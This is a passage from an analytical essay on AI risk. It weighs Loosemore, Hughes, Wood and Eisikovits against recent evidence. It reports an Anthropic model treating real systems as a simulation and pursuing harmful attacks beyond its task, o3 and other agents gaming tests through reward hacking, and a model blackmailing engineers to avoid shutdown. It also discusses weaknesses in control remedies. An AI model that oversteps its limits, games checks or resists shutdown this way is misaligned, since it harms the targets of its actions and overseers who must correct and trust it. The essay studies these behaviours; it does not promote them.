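Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognize the evidence by showing each piece in isolation to separate copies of the model. The copies classified 79 percent of the pieces as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion in only about 1 percent of cases. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, because the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified what it was already doing.

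Researchers then reran the model from a point just before it committed to a harmful plan, after adding stronger signs that its surroundings were real. The model acknowledged that its surroundings might be real in about 88 percent of runs, up from 11 percent, but it still went ahead about 45 percent of the time, much as before. Only telling it outright that it was dealing with the live internet reliably stopped it from pursuing the plan by its original route. A reminder to stay within the limits of the task stopped it in 90 percent of runs if the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40 percent if it had taken three more steps after the reminder.

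This behavior resembles Loosemore's Doctrine of Logical Infallibility more closely than the smile-counting AI does, because Mythos 5 held to a false belief about the world. Loosemore thought such a fault would affect everything an AI did, but in this case it seems to have been selective. Several times, Mythos 5 responded to signs that the internet was real by noting that its next step would work either way. To succeed at its task, a model needs accurate beliefs about what will work, but it can be much less careful about whether it ought to stop.

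Loosemore could reply that Mythos 5 was not a superintelligence, and that a machine would have to lose such blind spots to become one. Newer models did behave better in Anthropic's simulated version of the scenario. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are hard to interpret because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior, and the models that believed they were in a simulation were correct.

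Anthropic attributes the improvement to changes in training rather than to greater ability alone. These changes include exercises in which the task is impossible and the model can earn a reward only by accepting failure. An experimental version of Mythos 5 with more of this training averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), compared with 4.1 for the released version. The company also admits that its tests before release did not reveal such serious misbehavior. Engineers can correct a fault like this, but Loosemore was too confident that they would notice it during the AI's development.

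The other models' behavior depended more on whether the target was real or the attack was permitted. An unreleased research model abandoned its attack after identifying its target as real, although it usually continued when Anthropic reran that moment. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the company it had found as real but treated it as part of the exercise. It was much less likely to proceed when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

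### Neural networks trained with rewards

Loosemore expected systems with distributed motives to be stable in a way that logic-based AI could not be. Today's leading models are distributed in the sense that they are neural networks whose individual units often have no clear meaning. But developers also train them with rewards, through reinforcement learning, and Loosemore thought no advanced AI would ever work this way.

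Loosemore made his case in the essay *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?*, comparing reinforcement learning to the way a rat presses a lever by chance, receives food and presses it again. Psychologists had once hoped to explain all behavior this way, but rewards for complicated behavior often arrive years later. Someone who endures poverty at college and later gets a good job hasn't learned to do so by trying it many times. Loosemore argued that psychologists had to add so many mechanisms to their theory that these mechanisms, rather than reinforcement, explained the behavior.

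He accepted that reinforcement learning could work in small parts of an AI, but he didn't think it could control the whole system, because the computing power required would grow exponentially with the difficulty of the task. He estimated that learning to cook a meal this way would take all the computing power in the local cluster of galaxies, and that becoming as clever as Winnie-the-Pooh would take every molecule in the universe.

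He also thought that designers could easily fix the AI in Omohundro's paper by giving it an overriding goal that limited its pursuit of power. He complained that whenever he pointed out such fixes, his opponents changed the story to one in which reinforcement learning produced the AI's motives and no programmer had a chance to add the missing goal. A reader replied that a programmer can't simply forbid "power", and asked whether using the queen would count as too much power in a chess program.

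Loosemore was largely right about systems that start with nothing but rewards. Developers get around the problem by first training a network to predict human text. The network can then write plausible programs, so it earns rewards often enough to learn from them. This earlier training is a good example of extra machinery supplying much of a system's intelligence. But reinforcement learning can influence what a capable AI tends to do even if it isn't the main source of the AI's intelligence, and the arguments Loosemore was criticizing require only that influence.

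A simplified calculation shows how. Suppose that a model can solve a task honestly, for an average score of 0.6, or take a shortcut that fools the scoring program and always earns 1. Each round of training multiplies the odds of taking the shortcut by

e^(η × (R_shortcut − R_honest))

where R is the average reward for each method and η is the speed of learning. If η is 1, the odds grow by a factor of e^0.4, or about 1.5, per round. A model that starts by taking the shortcut 1 percent of the time will take it more than half the time after 12 rounds and about 97 percent of the time after 20. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the model knows that its designers would object. But if the designers improve the scoring program so that the shortcut earns 0, the odds fall by almost half in each round.

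Reinforcement learning can teach a model either to cheat or not to, depending on what is rewarded. Anthropic found evidence of both. Reinforcement learning exercises reduced biased reasoning in Mythos 5. In another experiment, researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in ways that encouraged reward hacking, then placed it in a simplified simulation of a real cyberattack. It carried out the attack in 38 percent of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models tested did so.

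That comparison counts against the idea that a distributed network is stable no matter how people train it. It doesn't test swarm relaxation, which nobody has built. Loosemore could blame every failure described here on the rewards. To check this, researchers would have to build an equally capable system without rewards and run the same tests on it.

Developers may instead come to rely more heavily on rewards. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, expect a new generation of AI agents to learn mainly from their own experience. *"The Era of Experience" Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem* accepts that future AI may resemble language models less than it resembles MuZero, a 2019 program that mastered board games and video games through reinforcement learning. But it strongly disputes Silver and Sutton's view that making such agents care about people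 is straightforward. If AI develops this way, the good behavior of today's language models will be weaker evidence of how future systems will behave.

### Bad conduct and lasting goals

Rewards can also give models preferences that nobody intended. MIRI recounts how OpenAI trained a model with a reward system that happened to score text higher if it mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The model learned to mention them, OpenAI used some of its output to train new models, and several of these became fixated on such creatures. This is a mild example of the strange drives that Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce. But mentioning goblins is a habit of speech, and a model could have it without having long-term goals.

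Carlsmith reviewed earlier cases of bad behavior and found that models were mostly trying to finish a task, pursue a recognizable aim such as helpfulness, or play a role. He had not seen an especially worrying case of a model turning on people for the sake of a strange long-term goal, though he warned that this could change fast.

The later evidence fits his description. Anthropic found no sign that its models had any goal in the four incidents beyond completing the exercises. It also searched about 481 million records of model activity for signs of unintended internet access and found no other incidents as serious, although such a search could miss other forms of misbehavior.

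Vaid tested whether cheating lasted. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, with no teammates' work to copy, compared with 32 percent of agents that had never seen one. When a fresh copy took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39 percent. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbors on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. Whether agents cheated seems to have depended heavily on their immediate context.

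Carlsmith complains that people who worry about AI often treat bad behavior as evidence that the problem is hard but don't treat good behavior as evidence that it is easier. The complaint is fair, but how much good behavior counts depends on which bad motivation it is meant to rule out. Suppose a well-motivated model passes a test 99 percent of the time. If a model with a crude urge to cheat would pass only half the time, a pass is evidence against that urge. If a model with a hidden long-term goal would also pass 99 percent of the time, because it was waiting until it was stronger, a pass is no evidence against that goal.

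o3's cheating on programming tests looks much more like a habit it picked up in training than the start of a plan. A model that was hiding a long-term goal would have little reason to cheat openly and risk having its developers retrain it. o3 described its tricks in its own code and notes, and METR found the cheating easy to detect.

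## How AI could be dangerous without wanting anything

Even if today's models have bad habits rather than lasting goals, James Hughes argues that the goals of the people who own and use them are enough to make powerful AI dangerous. David Wood, the IEET board member who helped draft the Technoprogressive Declaration, agrees but also expects a superintelligence to develop goals of its own.

### Hughes's case at Long Now Boston

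On May 30, 2026, Hughes and the philosopher Nir Eisikovits recorded an episode of *Prosthetic Gods* before an audience at Long Now Boston, a group that promotes long-term thinking. According to Long Now Boston's *AI and existential risk* (2026), they swapped their usual roles. Hughes, normally the optimist, argued that AI might end the human race, and Eisikovits, who calls himself a Luddite, tried to refute him. Hughes was therefore partly acting, but the hosts write in the episode notes on the *Prosthetic Gods* site that he takes catastrophe seriously even if AI has no consciousness or agency "in any rich sense".

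Hughes split AGI into three parts: software that can replace human labor, systems that improve themselves, and a machine that "wakes up" with self-awareness and wants of its own. He said the first already exists, the second has begun, and the third is speculative. The first two don't depend on the third. A program that does an accountant's job puts the accountant out of work whether or not it has an inner life, and a company can use one AI to design a better one even if neither cares about the result.

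Speaking as a sociologist, he described AIs as sociotechnical systems, which nobody can understand apart from the people and organizations around them. An AI reflects the interests of the corporation that built it and of the people who use it. He said that a tool as powerful as a nuclear weapon is dangerous in anyone's hands, whether or not it ever becomes conscious.

Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the basic danger of superintelligence is the power it would give people, including the power to create dangerous technologies more easily. He thinks many people mistakenly dismiss existential risk altogether because they find a rogue AI implausible. But a perfectly obedient AI would still obey someone who asked it to create a plague. Nielsen also argues that much of the work on aligning AI speeds up progress toward catastrophic abilities.

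### From a company's interests to a disaster

A company profits by releasing a capable model before its rivals. The company decides what to reward the model for, how long to test it and whom to sell it to, and it suffers only part of the harm from bad decisions.

Suppose that skipping another year of tests would earn a company $200 billion but carry a 1 percent chance of a disaster that costs the world $100 trillion. The company can't lose more than it is worth, say $2 trillion. Its expected loss is therefore 0.01 × $2 trillion, or $20 billion, so skipping the tests leaves it $180 billion better off on average. The world's expected loss is $1 trillion, five times the $200 billion gain. The company could cause a disaster that nobody there wanted, using a model with no goals. Hughes described this problem in 2002, when he argued that markets can't handle a danger too large for any insurer to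 cover.

The owners of AI companies should be more careful because a disaster that killed everyone would kill them too. Wood (2024), in *Notes from BGI24*, considers making this argument to reckless developers, since there is no point in an AI that makes you rich and then kills you, but he thinks some would take the risk anyway because they believe they are invincible.

Competition makes restraint even less attractive. If five companies each run an independent 1 percent risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9 percent. If one company holds back, the chance falls only to about 3.9 percent, and that company gives up its entire profit.

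In *The Oligarch Control Problem*, Wood (2025) argues that once AGI can do almost every job better than people, most people will have no economic value. They will also lose their bargaining power, because a strike works only if the employer needs the workers. The owners of AGI, whom Wood calls oligarchs, could afford to provide for everyone. But each might reasonably fear an attack by another, especially when a new advance is about to give one of them a brief lead. Wood expects them to put their own security first, and he thinks some may be tempted to attack before a rival can. They needn't be particularly bad people, because the cause would be "structural incentives rather than innate psychology".

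This story depends on private owners keeping control of AGI and governments letting them. Hughes's proposal to make AGI a public utility would change the first condition. But governments also fear one another, so they could still have a motive for a first strike under public ownership.

### Eisikovits's replies

Eisikovits answered that technical genius doesn't make someone good at predicting the future. He cited Socrates on craftsmen who master their own trade and then presume to speak about everything else. Geoffrey Hinton won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, but Eisikovits said this is no evidence that he can predict what the machines will do.

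Hinton estimates a 20 percent chance of catastrophe within 20 years, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*. Eisikovits is right that such an estimate depends on politics as well as computer science, and that a Nobel Prize doesn't make it reliable. But the estimate also depends on how training shapes a network, which Hinton knows a lot about. Anyone who distrusts predictions in general should also distrust confident predictions that things will turn out well.

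Eisikovits also suggested that talk of doom is partly self-aggrandizement and partly good marketing. A company that warns its product could end the world is also advertising how powerful the product is. This may explain why some executives talk about doom, but their warnings could still be true even if their motives are selfish.

Eisikovits's other two objections are about how anyone gets things done. He thinks people who fear AI overrate raw intelligence as a source of success. Many brilliant people do have little power, but differences between people may be a poor guide to what happens when one kind of creature is far more intelligent than another. In Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, Wood says humans keep control of gorillas, elephants and tigers, which are much stronger than they are, through technology, strength of numbers and cunning. An advanced AI might have all of these, since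 it could invent tools, run as thousands of copies and outwit people. Eisikovits could fairly reply that humans got where they are through many generations of cooperation, not through intelligence alone.

He also argued that even a very capable AI would need "boots on the ground" to cause a catastrophe, and that its plan could easily fail at many points. A plan with ten steps, each with an even chance of failing, would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. This is a good reason to doubt any particular doomsday story, but a weaker reason to doubt that any such catastrophe will happen, because people might try many different plans. With a thousand independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 62 percent. Better AI could also make every step easier. If each step had a 90 percent chance of success, a single attempt would succeed about 35 percent of the time.

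People could also do the physical work. Years earlier, Hughes told Richard Eskow in an interview for the Buddhist magazine Tricycle that someone could make a terrible virus with a DNA printer and "wipe us all out". He was talking about new technologies in general and people with amoral goals. An AI that taught such a person the difficult parts would remove some of the steps that could easily fail, even if the AI had no interest in viruses.

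Eisikovits joked that out of a hundred minutes of worrying, he would spend ninety-nine on nuclear weapons and the last one eating peanuts. Nuclear weapons don't want anything, so he evidently agrees with Hughes that an object without desires can be catastrophically dangerous. They disagree mainly about whether AI will ever be that powerful.

The two speakers disagreed less about what the summary calls existential risk "with a small 'e'", the slow erosion of how people live. Both had warned early on that extinction might be the least interesting question of the evening. They worried about AI companions and therapists, students who hardly write anymore, and the human tendency to see a person in anything that talks back. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the ship's computer, HAL, refuses to let the astronaut Dave back on board. Eisikovits suggested that the real danger is that Dave will come to prefer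 HAL to his fellow astronauts, because HAL is endlessly patient and makes films to suit Dave's taste.

A company's interests could easily lead to this kind of harm. If a company earns more when people spend longer with an AI companion, it can test two versions and keep the one people find harder to leave. After many such tests, the companion may be very good at keeping lonely people away from other people, although nobody at the company intended this and the software doesn't care how long anyone stays.

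Such a loss would usually be easier to reverse than extinction, since schools can start teaching writing again. People also disagree about what counts as a loss. Eisikovits fears that what makes people distinctively human will erode, whereas Hughes believes that people can change human nature and probably will. A technoprogressive has little reason to object to a habit just because it is new, but has good reason to object if a company encouraged it for profit and it harmed users.

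### What a machine would need to have a self

Hughes, a former Buddhist monk, has also written about what a machine would need to become sentient. According to a summary on the Buddhist news site Buddhistdoor, he argues in "Compassionate AI and Selfless Robots", a chapter in a 2012 book on robot ethics, that in Buddhist psychology self-awareness comes only with the illusion of a self and a craving for that self. Buddhists deny that anyone has a permanent self, and Hughes told Eskow that he thinks of the self as a process. To be sentient in the Buddhist sense, a machine would therefore need not only intelligence but also the same illusion about itself that people have. Hughes returned to the subject in July 2025 in *The Dharma of Digital Agents*, an essay on Buddhist perspectives on AI and identity in the IEET's newsletter.

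If he is right, a machine deliberately built to be self-aware would cling to its own existence. He also thinks many ways of building such a machine would be wrong. Buddhists consider a human life the best starting point for enlightenment, so a self-aware machine that could never become more than an animal would be trapped in that condition. Designing one to be permanently tormented or violent would be even worse. Permanent bliss would also be wrong, because a machine that felt too much of it couldn't empathize with the suffering of others or gain deeper insight.

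Hughes would accept a machine that could outgrow its illusions. It would first have to learn that objects persist, as a baby does, and then learn to see that everything is connected and always changing, while still being able to use the ordinary view in everyday life. According to IEET's *Buddhism and Robot Ethics* (2015), he considers it unethical to create self-aware machines designed only to satisfy human needs.

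Hughes rules out the obvious way to make a self-aware AI safe, which is to make it a contented servant. He would accept only a machine that is free to change how it understands itself, and its makers couldn't be sure what it would want afterward. Not building self-aware machines would be simpler, and by Hughes's own division of AGI, people could still have software that does their work.

Wood doubts that everything people call consciousness comes in one package. In Mindplex's *Conscious AI* (2025), he separates six aspects of it:

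- pain and panic
- volition
- self-valuation, or a special regard for one's own existence
- moral rights
- empathy
- joy and wonder

He thinks an AI with volition might reject the ethics its builders gave it, and that one with self-valuation might react forcefully if threatened with dismantling. Empathy might make an AI gentler, though he points out that people regularly slaughter other sentient beings. If these aspects are separable, engineers might be able to build a machine that feels joy and has no fear of being switched off. If Hughes is right, a self-aware machine couldn't start out that way. It would be hard to tell who is right by observing machines because, as Wood notes, a machine could imitate most of the outward signs.

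Hughes's Buddhist argument is about wanting as a felt craving, but a machine can be dangerous without craving anything if it tends to choose whatever leads to a certain result. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, would resist being switched off without having any feelings about its existence. Wood likewise argues that a desire for self-preservation can arise "purely from logical considerations", in reply to people who expect a superintelligence to have no survival instinct because it has no amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear.

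### Wood's doubts about simple remedies

Wood therefore fears both the owners of AI and AI itself. He suggests that a superintelligence that noticed deep contradictions in its own design might override the moral principles its makers had tried to build in, but Loosemore expected such a machine to ask its engineers for repairs. Neither prediction follows from the contradiction alone, because a machine with two conflicting rules can restore consistency by dropping either one, and which one it drops depends on its other goals.

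In August 2025 Wood estimated a 1 in 12 chance that the world of 2045 would be much like today's, though he stressed that his figures were rough. He expects an upheaval that will be either wonderful or dreadful.

Wood's 2024 notes come from a summit on beneficial AI, where he and about a dozen others spent a session looking for ways to prevent an AI catastrophe. Whenever someone suggested a remedy, others found a serious flaw in it, and by the end the mood was "pretty despondent". The table lists some of the remedies and the objections he recorded.

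| Remedy | Objection |
|---|---|
| Build AI as a passive tool | People can easily turn it into part of a system that acts, and it might develop agency unexpectedly |
| Keep AI in a virtual environment and let people check its advice before anyone acts on it | The people checking may miss an error, and other developers may skip the checks |
| Have AI ask people whenever it is unsure of their approval | This is slow, rivals would ask less often, and some of the people might be psychopaths |
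| Demand proof of safety before any action on weapons or dangerous laboratories | A more intelligent AI could find a route that nobody had thought to block |
| Trust AI to enjoy having people around | It could simulate creatures that it found more entertaining |

The objection to passive tools fits Hughes's account well. A person with a goal, using a tool without one, can do everything people fear from a machine with a goal. The objection about asking for approval adds a practical difficulty to the off-switch game, in which the robot has no competitors and can wait for an answer.

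Another remedy is to build only narrow AI, meaning systems made for one kind of task, such as DeepMind's AlphaFold, which has transformed the study of proteins. Wood has three doubts about it. Narrow systems have already been involved in failures that killed hundreds of people, or thousands by some estimates, and he expects worse disasters as they become more powerful. A system that its makers expect to stay narrow might also become general, because experts don't agree on what would make a narrow system general. Finally, some developers might build AGI anyway to get ahead of the others.

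The second doubt is the most serious, since it would apply even if every developer obeyed the rule. Wood mentions, in Transpolitica's *To AGI or not AGI?*, a chapter of his book *The Singularity Principles*, that four DeepMind researchers suggested in 2021 that maximizing a reward could be enough to produce general intelligence. He calls this a minority view but says it would be rash to rule it out. Loosemore ruled it out. If the DeepMind researchers are right, a company could produce general intelligence by making an ordinary reward-trained system larger. Language models have already gone some way in this direction, since developers first trained them only to predict text and then found they could do many other tasks.

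Stopping at narrow AI would also mean giving up what people hope to gain from AGI. Wood quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who sees AGI as a possible way to solve problems from cancer to climate change. Wood thinks people would accept the loss more readily if they believed that narrow AI and other technologies could solve the same problems.

Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human*, is more confident that people can stop in time, and argues that they should build something other than AGI and superintelligence. Wood has moved closer to this position. He now favors a worldwide pause on work that could lead to self-improving AGI, and thinks that people could achieve abundance for all with AI "only modestly more capable than what we have today". When a reader objected that developers would keep improving AI until it became AGI, Wood admitted that the line between the two looks hard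 to draw, but said that people don't give up on every hard problem. He still hasn't drawn a sharp line, so his earlier doubt about systems that cross it by accident remains.

### Goals that no company or user holds

One risk-focused objection to Hughes's claim that an AI reflects the interests of the people around it is that training can produce goals that none of those people has. OpenAI had no interest in the goblins that several of its models became fixated on, and METR didn't want o3 to cheat. Hinton goes further, arguing that AI systems will naturally develop an instinct for self-preservation and seek power to achieve their goals. As evidence, he cites a model that tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down. This happened in a test and doesn't establish that the model had a lasting goal, but no company would want its product to behave that way.

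Hughes could answer that companies are still responsible. Someone at OpenAI chose the reward that favored goblins, and a company in a hurry has less time to find such mistakes. But a company can cause a model to learn a goal that the company doesn't share. A landlord who saves money on wiring may cause a fire, and the landlord's interests explain why the wiring was bad, but not where the fire will start or how to put it out. To find out what a model has learned to pursue, someone has to study the model and its training as well as the company's finances.

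For now, developers can withdraw or retrain a model that picks up a strange goal. As long as they can, their interests largely determine how much harm the goal does, because they decide how quickly to act and how much money they are willing to lose. Hughes's account would work much less well for an AI that could stop its makers from correcting it. Such an AI might act on goals that nobody gave it, and its owners would be in as much danger as everyone else.

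Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that training gives a powerful AI a dangerous goal of this kind, and a 20 percent chance that the owners of an obedient AI would use it disastrously. The chance of avoiding both is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent. Perfectly responsible owners would raise it to 90 percent, and perfect training would raise it to 80 percent. Making AGI a public utility might improve how people use it, but if the utility trained its models with the same faulty rewards, they would develop the same strange goals.

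But public owners might be in less of a hurry. If the extra time halved the risk from training to 5 percent, the chance of avoiding both disasters would rise to 0.95 × 0.8, or 76 percent, even if the owners were no wiser about using AI. The public can also add to the hurry, since people who hope a superintelligence will cure aging have a reason to want it before they die. In *Removing the pressure to rush*, Wood (2026) argues that one way to reduce the danger from AI is to fund experiments on extending the lives of middle-aged mice. He works part-time for the organization behind the experiments, so he has an interest in the conclusion. But if people saw that medicine could slow aging without a superintelligence, some might be willing to wait longer for one.

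## Hughes's comparison of AI doom with religious millennialism

People who hope a superintelligence will cure aging and people who fear it will kill everyone agree that it would end the world as they know it. Many religious believers have expected an equally sudden and total change. James Hughes thinks people who write about AI have picked up some of these believers' bad habits.

In *Millennial Tendencies in Responses to Apocalyptic Threats*, Hughes defines millennialism as the expectation that this world will end and a perfect one will replace it, with a redeemer who defeats the wicked and rewards the good. The term comes from the thousand-year reign of Christ in the Book of Revelation. Hughes also finds this expectation among Chinese peasants who followed men claiming to be the next Buddha, and among revolutionary socialists who trusted in science rather than prophecy. The essay is a chapter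 of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Hughes also presented the argument in a talk, *Avoiding Millennialist Cognitive Biases* (2008), at an Oxford conference on such risks, so his audience already took catastrophe seriously.

### Kinds of millennialism and views of AI

Hughes's main modern example is the Singularity, a term the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge uses for the point when machines smarter than people make the future unpredictable. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects it in 2045 and thinks people will then be able to merge with the machines and leave their aging bodies. Some writers call this the "techno-rapture", after the Christian belief that God will carry away the faithful before the worst of the end times. The computer scientist Hans Moravec predicted that more advanced beings would probably consume anyone who stayed on Earth too long. Hughes compares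 this to damnation for people who adopt new technology late.

Hughes sorts millennialists by how they expect history to turn out and what they think people can do about it. He doesn't give an AI example for every type, but each type has a fairly close AI counterpart.

| Type | What believers expect | One of Hughes's examples | A similar view of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premillennialism | Terrible times, then rescue by a power that people can't influence | The Millerites, who worked out a timetable for Christ's return from the Bible | The Singularity will come on schedule, and people who merge with the machines will be saved |
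| Amillennialism | The new age has already begun, through some institution | The early Catholic Church's view of itself | People and computers are already joining into a "global brain" |
| Post-millennialism | People must build the better world themselves | Christian campaigners against slavery | People can use AI to create lasting peace and plenty |
| Messianism | One leader or movement must bring about the new age | Osama bin Laden's followers | A small team must build a safe superintelligence before anyone else builds a dangerous one |
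| Utopianism | History is bound to end well | The Enlightenment belief in inevitable progress | Kurzweil's forecasts |
| Apocalypticism | A cataclysm, perhaps with nothing after it | Fear of nuclear war | AI will kill everyone |

The same hope can fit more than one of these types. CDAMM's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, an entry in a reference work on apocalyptic movements, treats the optimistic view of AI as a form of postmillennialism, because people create the golden age. Kurzweil's version is closer to premillennialism, because he thinks the trends will continue whatever people do.

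The comparison works less well for AI doom than for the Singularity. Hughes points out that nearly all religious catastrophes lead to something better. Even in Norse myth, where gods and humans lose their last battle, a new earth appears and a few survivors live on it in peace. The idea of an ending with nothing after it became popular only in the nuclear age, when people had good reason to think it could happen. *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025) notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky's ambitions for humanity include perfect health and immortality, so he does have a heaven as well as a hell. But believing in AI doom doesn't save anyone from it. Christians who await the Last Judgment usually hope to be saved, while Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to kill him along with everyone else.

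### Four errors

Hughes warns against four errors. He calls utopian optimism the manic error and apocalyptic pessimism the depressive error. The other two are fatalism, the belief that nothing anyone does can change the outcome, and messianism, the belief that a particular person, group or project has a unique role in saving the world.

The investor Marc Andreessen is a more recent example of the optimist. According to The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!*, he writes "we believe" 113 times in his manifesto and equates slowing AI down with murder, on the grounds that the delay will cost lives. He fits another of Hughes's warnings, that millennialists tend to divide the world into believers and enemies.

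Hughes chose Bill Joy as the pessimist. Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, called in 2000 for a voluntary worldwide halt to work on genetics, robotics and nanotechnology. He argued that these technologies, unlike guns, could copy themselves. In 2005 he and Kurzweil condemned scientists for publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus because they thought it could help terrorists build a weapon. A year later, a team at the US National Institutes of Health had used the genome to develop a vaccine. Joy and Kurzweil may have been right about the terrorists, but a ban on publishing the genome might have delayed the vaccine.

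Psychologists at the University of British Columbia have found some support for Hughes's worry about fatalism. People who thought that divine forces control the apocalypse were less likely to favor preventive measures, according to UBC's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*. People who think that technology controls events might react differently, but those who see no point in regulating AI because they think it can't be stopped clearly resemble the believers in divine control.

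Hughes says that a belief can fit one of these descriptions and still be right. People were justified in fearing the worst during the Cuban missile crisis, and humanity would be helpless against a burst of gamma rays from colliding stars. He recommends a kind of cognitive therapy, in which people who study catastrophes check whether they have ignored evidence against their first reaction.

He also thinks apocalyptic fear can be useful. In the late 1990s, programmers warned that computers that stored years as two digits would mistake 2000 for 1900 and fail. Some Christians saw a sign of the end times, and some people bought guns and generators. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing or replacing old systems, and 1 January 2000 passed quietly. Many analysts think the repairs prevented serious failures, although preventing them can make the warnings look like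 a false alarm afterward. People still argue about how many of the repairs were necessary.

Hughes used public health as an example of misdirected fear. He argued that after 2001 the US government had concentrated on bioterrorism even though a natural pandemic was both more likely and more deadly, and he wondered whether people had too little apocalyptic anxiety about new diseases. Covid-19 arrived 12 years after he published this. His method can therefore show people that they are worrying too little, as well as calm them down.

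Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, used the four errors to examine his own faith. In *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism*, Cannon (2008) told fellow Mormons that they could read grim prophecies as warnings of outcomes to work against rather than descriptions of a fixed future. People who warn about AI can say the same of their forecasts, because a forecast of doom is fatalistic only if the forecaster thinks nobody can prevent it.

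### The messianic charge against Yudkowsky's institute

In 2012 Hughes applied the comparison to Yudkowsky's organization, MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. Its staff hoped to build a friendly superintelligence that would protect humanity from dangerous ones. Hughes called this the "messianic" version of belief in the Singularity and thought it was magical thinking, like asking a god to come down and save everybody. He wrote that he had made the criticism in 2008, although the main text of the published chapter names neither Yudkowsky nor the institute.

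His political objection was more serious. Nobody needs to organize to bring about the Singularity if technology advances on its own, or to win an election if governments are too slow and stupid to prevent a disaster. That leaves a few programmers to decide between paradise and extinction. Hughes thought this helped explain why so many libertarians were drawn to the idea, and he noted that Peter Thiel was the institute's main backer. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* argues more broadly that a line of thought now powerful in large technology companies has long treated technology as a way out of political disputes.

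Hughes had a stake in this quarrel. He wrote that libertarians and believers in the Singularity had campaigned in 2009 to take over the board of the World Transhumanist Association and had pushed out the left. Readers therefore have reason to check his account of his opponents, though it may still be accurate.

Hughes was right to doubt that a small institute would build the first superintelligence. Large companies with enormous budgets have built the most capable AI systems. The charge of ignoring politics fits Kurzweil better than Yudkowsky, who now wants governments to stop anyone from building a superintelligence. A democrat might dislike Yudkowsky's proposal, but it relies mainly on governments.

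Hughes also quoted a reply to this comparison, a passage from Wikipedia's page on Singularitarianism that he presumed a believer had written. Its author admits that the Singularity bears some likeness to the Rapture but lists ten differences, including that people would cause the Singularity, that its nature would depend on what they did, that insiders would get no special treatment, and that the belief rests on evidence.

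Some of these replies are better than others. Kurzweil can't easily use the one about human action, since he insists that his trends have continued through wars, plagues and depressions. Historians of technology reply that he leaves out trends that stalled. Hughes also doubted the claim that insiders would get no special treatment, because he thought most believers expected people like themselves to be among the lucky ones who merged with the machines. But "no revenge against non-believers" and "no anthropomorphism" are good answers on behalf of people who fear AI. The machine they fear doesn't judge anyone. It destroys people because they are in its way, whether or not they warned about it.

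### When the origin of a belief matters

Critics still use the comparison, often less carefully than Hughes did. In *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, Watkins (2025) attributes Yudkowsky's views to an obsession with death and a fear of a "techno-deity". In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) describes a "techno-utopian dream", spread by futurists such as Moravec and Kurzweil, in which technology mends a broken world and frees the mind from the body.

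Concluding that a belief is false because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Even if Watkins is right about Yudkowsky's psychology, an AI that maximizes the wrong quantity would still have a reason to resist correction, and o3 would still have cheated on its programming tests.

Readers of Dale Carrico's blog argued about the comparison with religion in 2007. Carrico used the word "Superlative" for extravagant talk about future technology, including superintelligence. In the comments on *The Superlative Summary*, a reader who signed as "Utilitarian" listed ten criticisms that Carrico seemed to be making, including that enthusiasts ignored the doubts of mainstream scientists, that they underrated politics, and that believers in the Singularity were religious cultists. Utilitarian accepted several of these points but replied to the last that people take homeopathic remedies and antibiotics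 for similar motives, so nobody can find out by studying those motives that only the antibiotics work.

Another commenter, jimf, answered that nobody inside the movement was examining its claims impartially. He recalled a programmer who had apologized on a mailing list because he had "almost destroyed the world last Christmas" by trying to write an AI, and said that nobody there had found this outrageous. Utilitarian agreed that the chance of an amateur destroying the world this way was close to zero, but pointed out that the movement had many prominent thinkers who criticized one another. jimf's story is a good reason not to accept an opinion merely because a group shares it, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a large company could build something dangerous.

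A rule from probability theory shows how much the origin of a belief should matter. When people raise an alarm, a listener should update the odds of danger as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(alarm if the danger is real) / P(alarm if it is not)

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5 percent chance that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, then learns that a group of researchers is alarmed. The table shows what the listener's new estimate should be, assuming the researchers had an 80 percent chance of raising the alarm if the danger were real.

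| Chance that they would raise the alarm if there were no danger | Listener's new estimate |
|---|---|
| 20% | 17% |
| 60% | 7% |
| 80% | 5% |

In the last row, the researchers are so drawn to apocalyptic ideas that they would have raised the alarm whether or not the danger was real. Their alarm is not evidence either way, so the listener should go back to 5 percent, not to zero. The estimate should fall below 5 percent only if the researchers are more likely to raise the alarm when there is no danger than when there is.

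The calculation applies only to someone who relies on the researchers' judgment. Anyone who can follow their arguments or repeat their experiments has other evidence, which doesn't depend on why the researchers became interested in the subject. For example, METR's description of how o3 cheated is equally informative whether or not millennialist ideas influenced the people who wrote it.

A suspicious origin should therefore lower confidence most in claims that rest on little besides judgment, such as predicted dates. Hughes cites the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who noticed that people who predict an electronic escape from the body usually expect it within their own lifetimes. This pattern is a good reason to distrust their dates, because little evidence favors one year over another. Estimates of the probability of doom also depend heavily on judgment, because nobody has observed a superintelligence.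 The comparison with millennialism gives more reason to doubt someone who is 99 percent certain of extinction than the argument that an AI with the wrong goal would be hard to stop.

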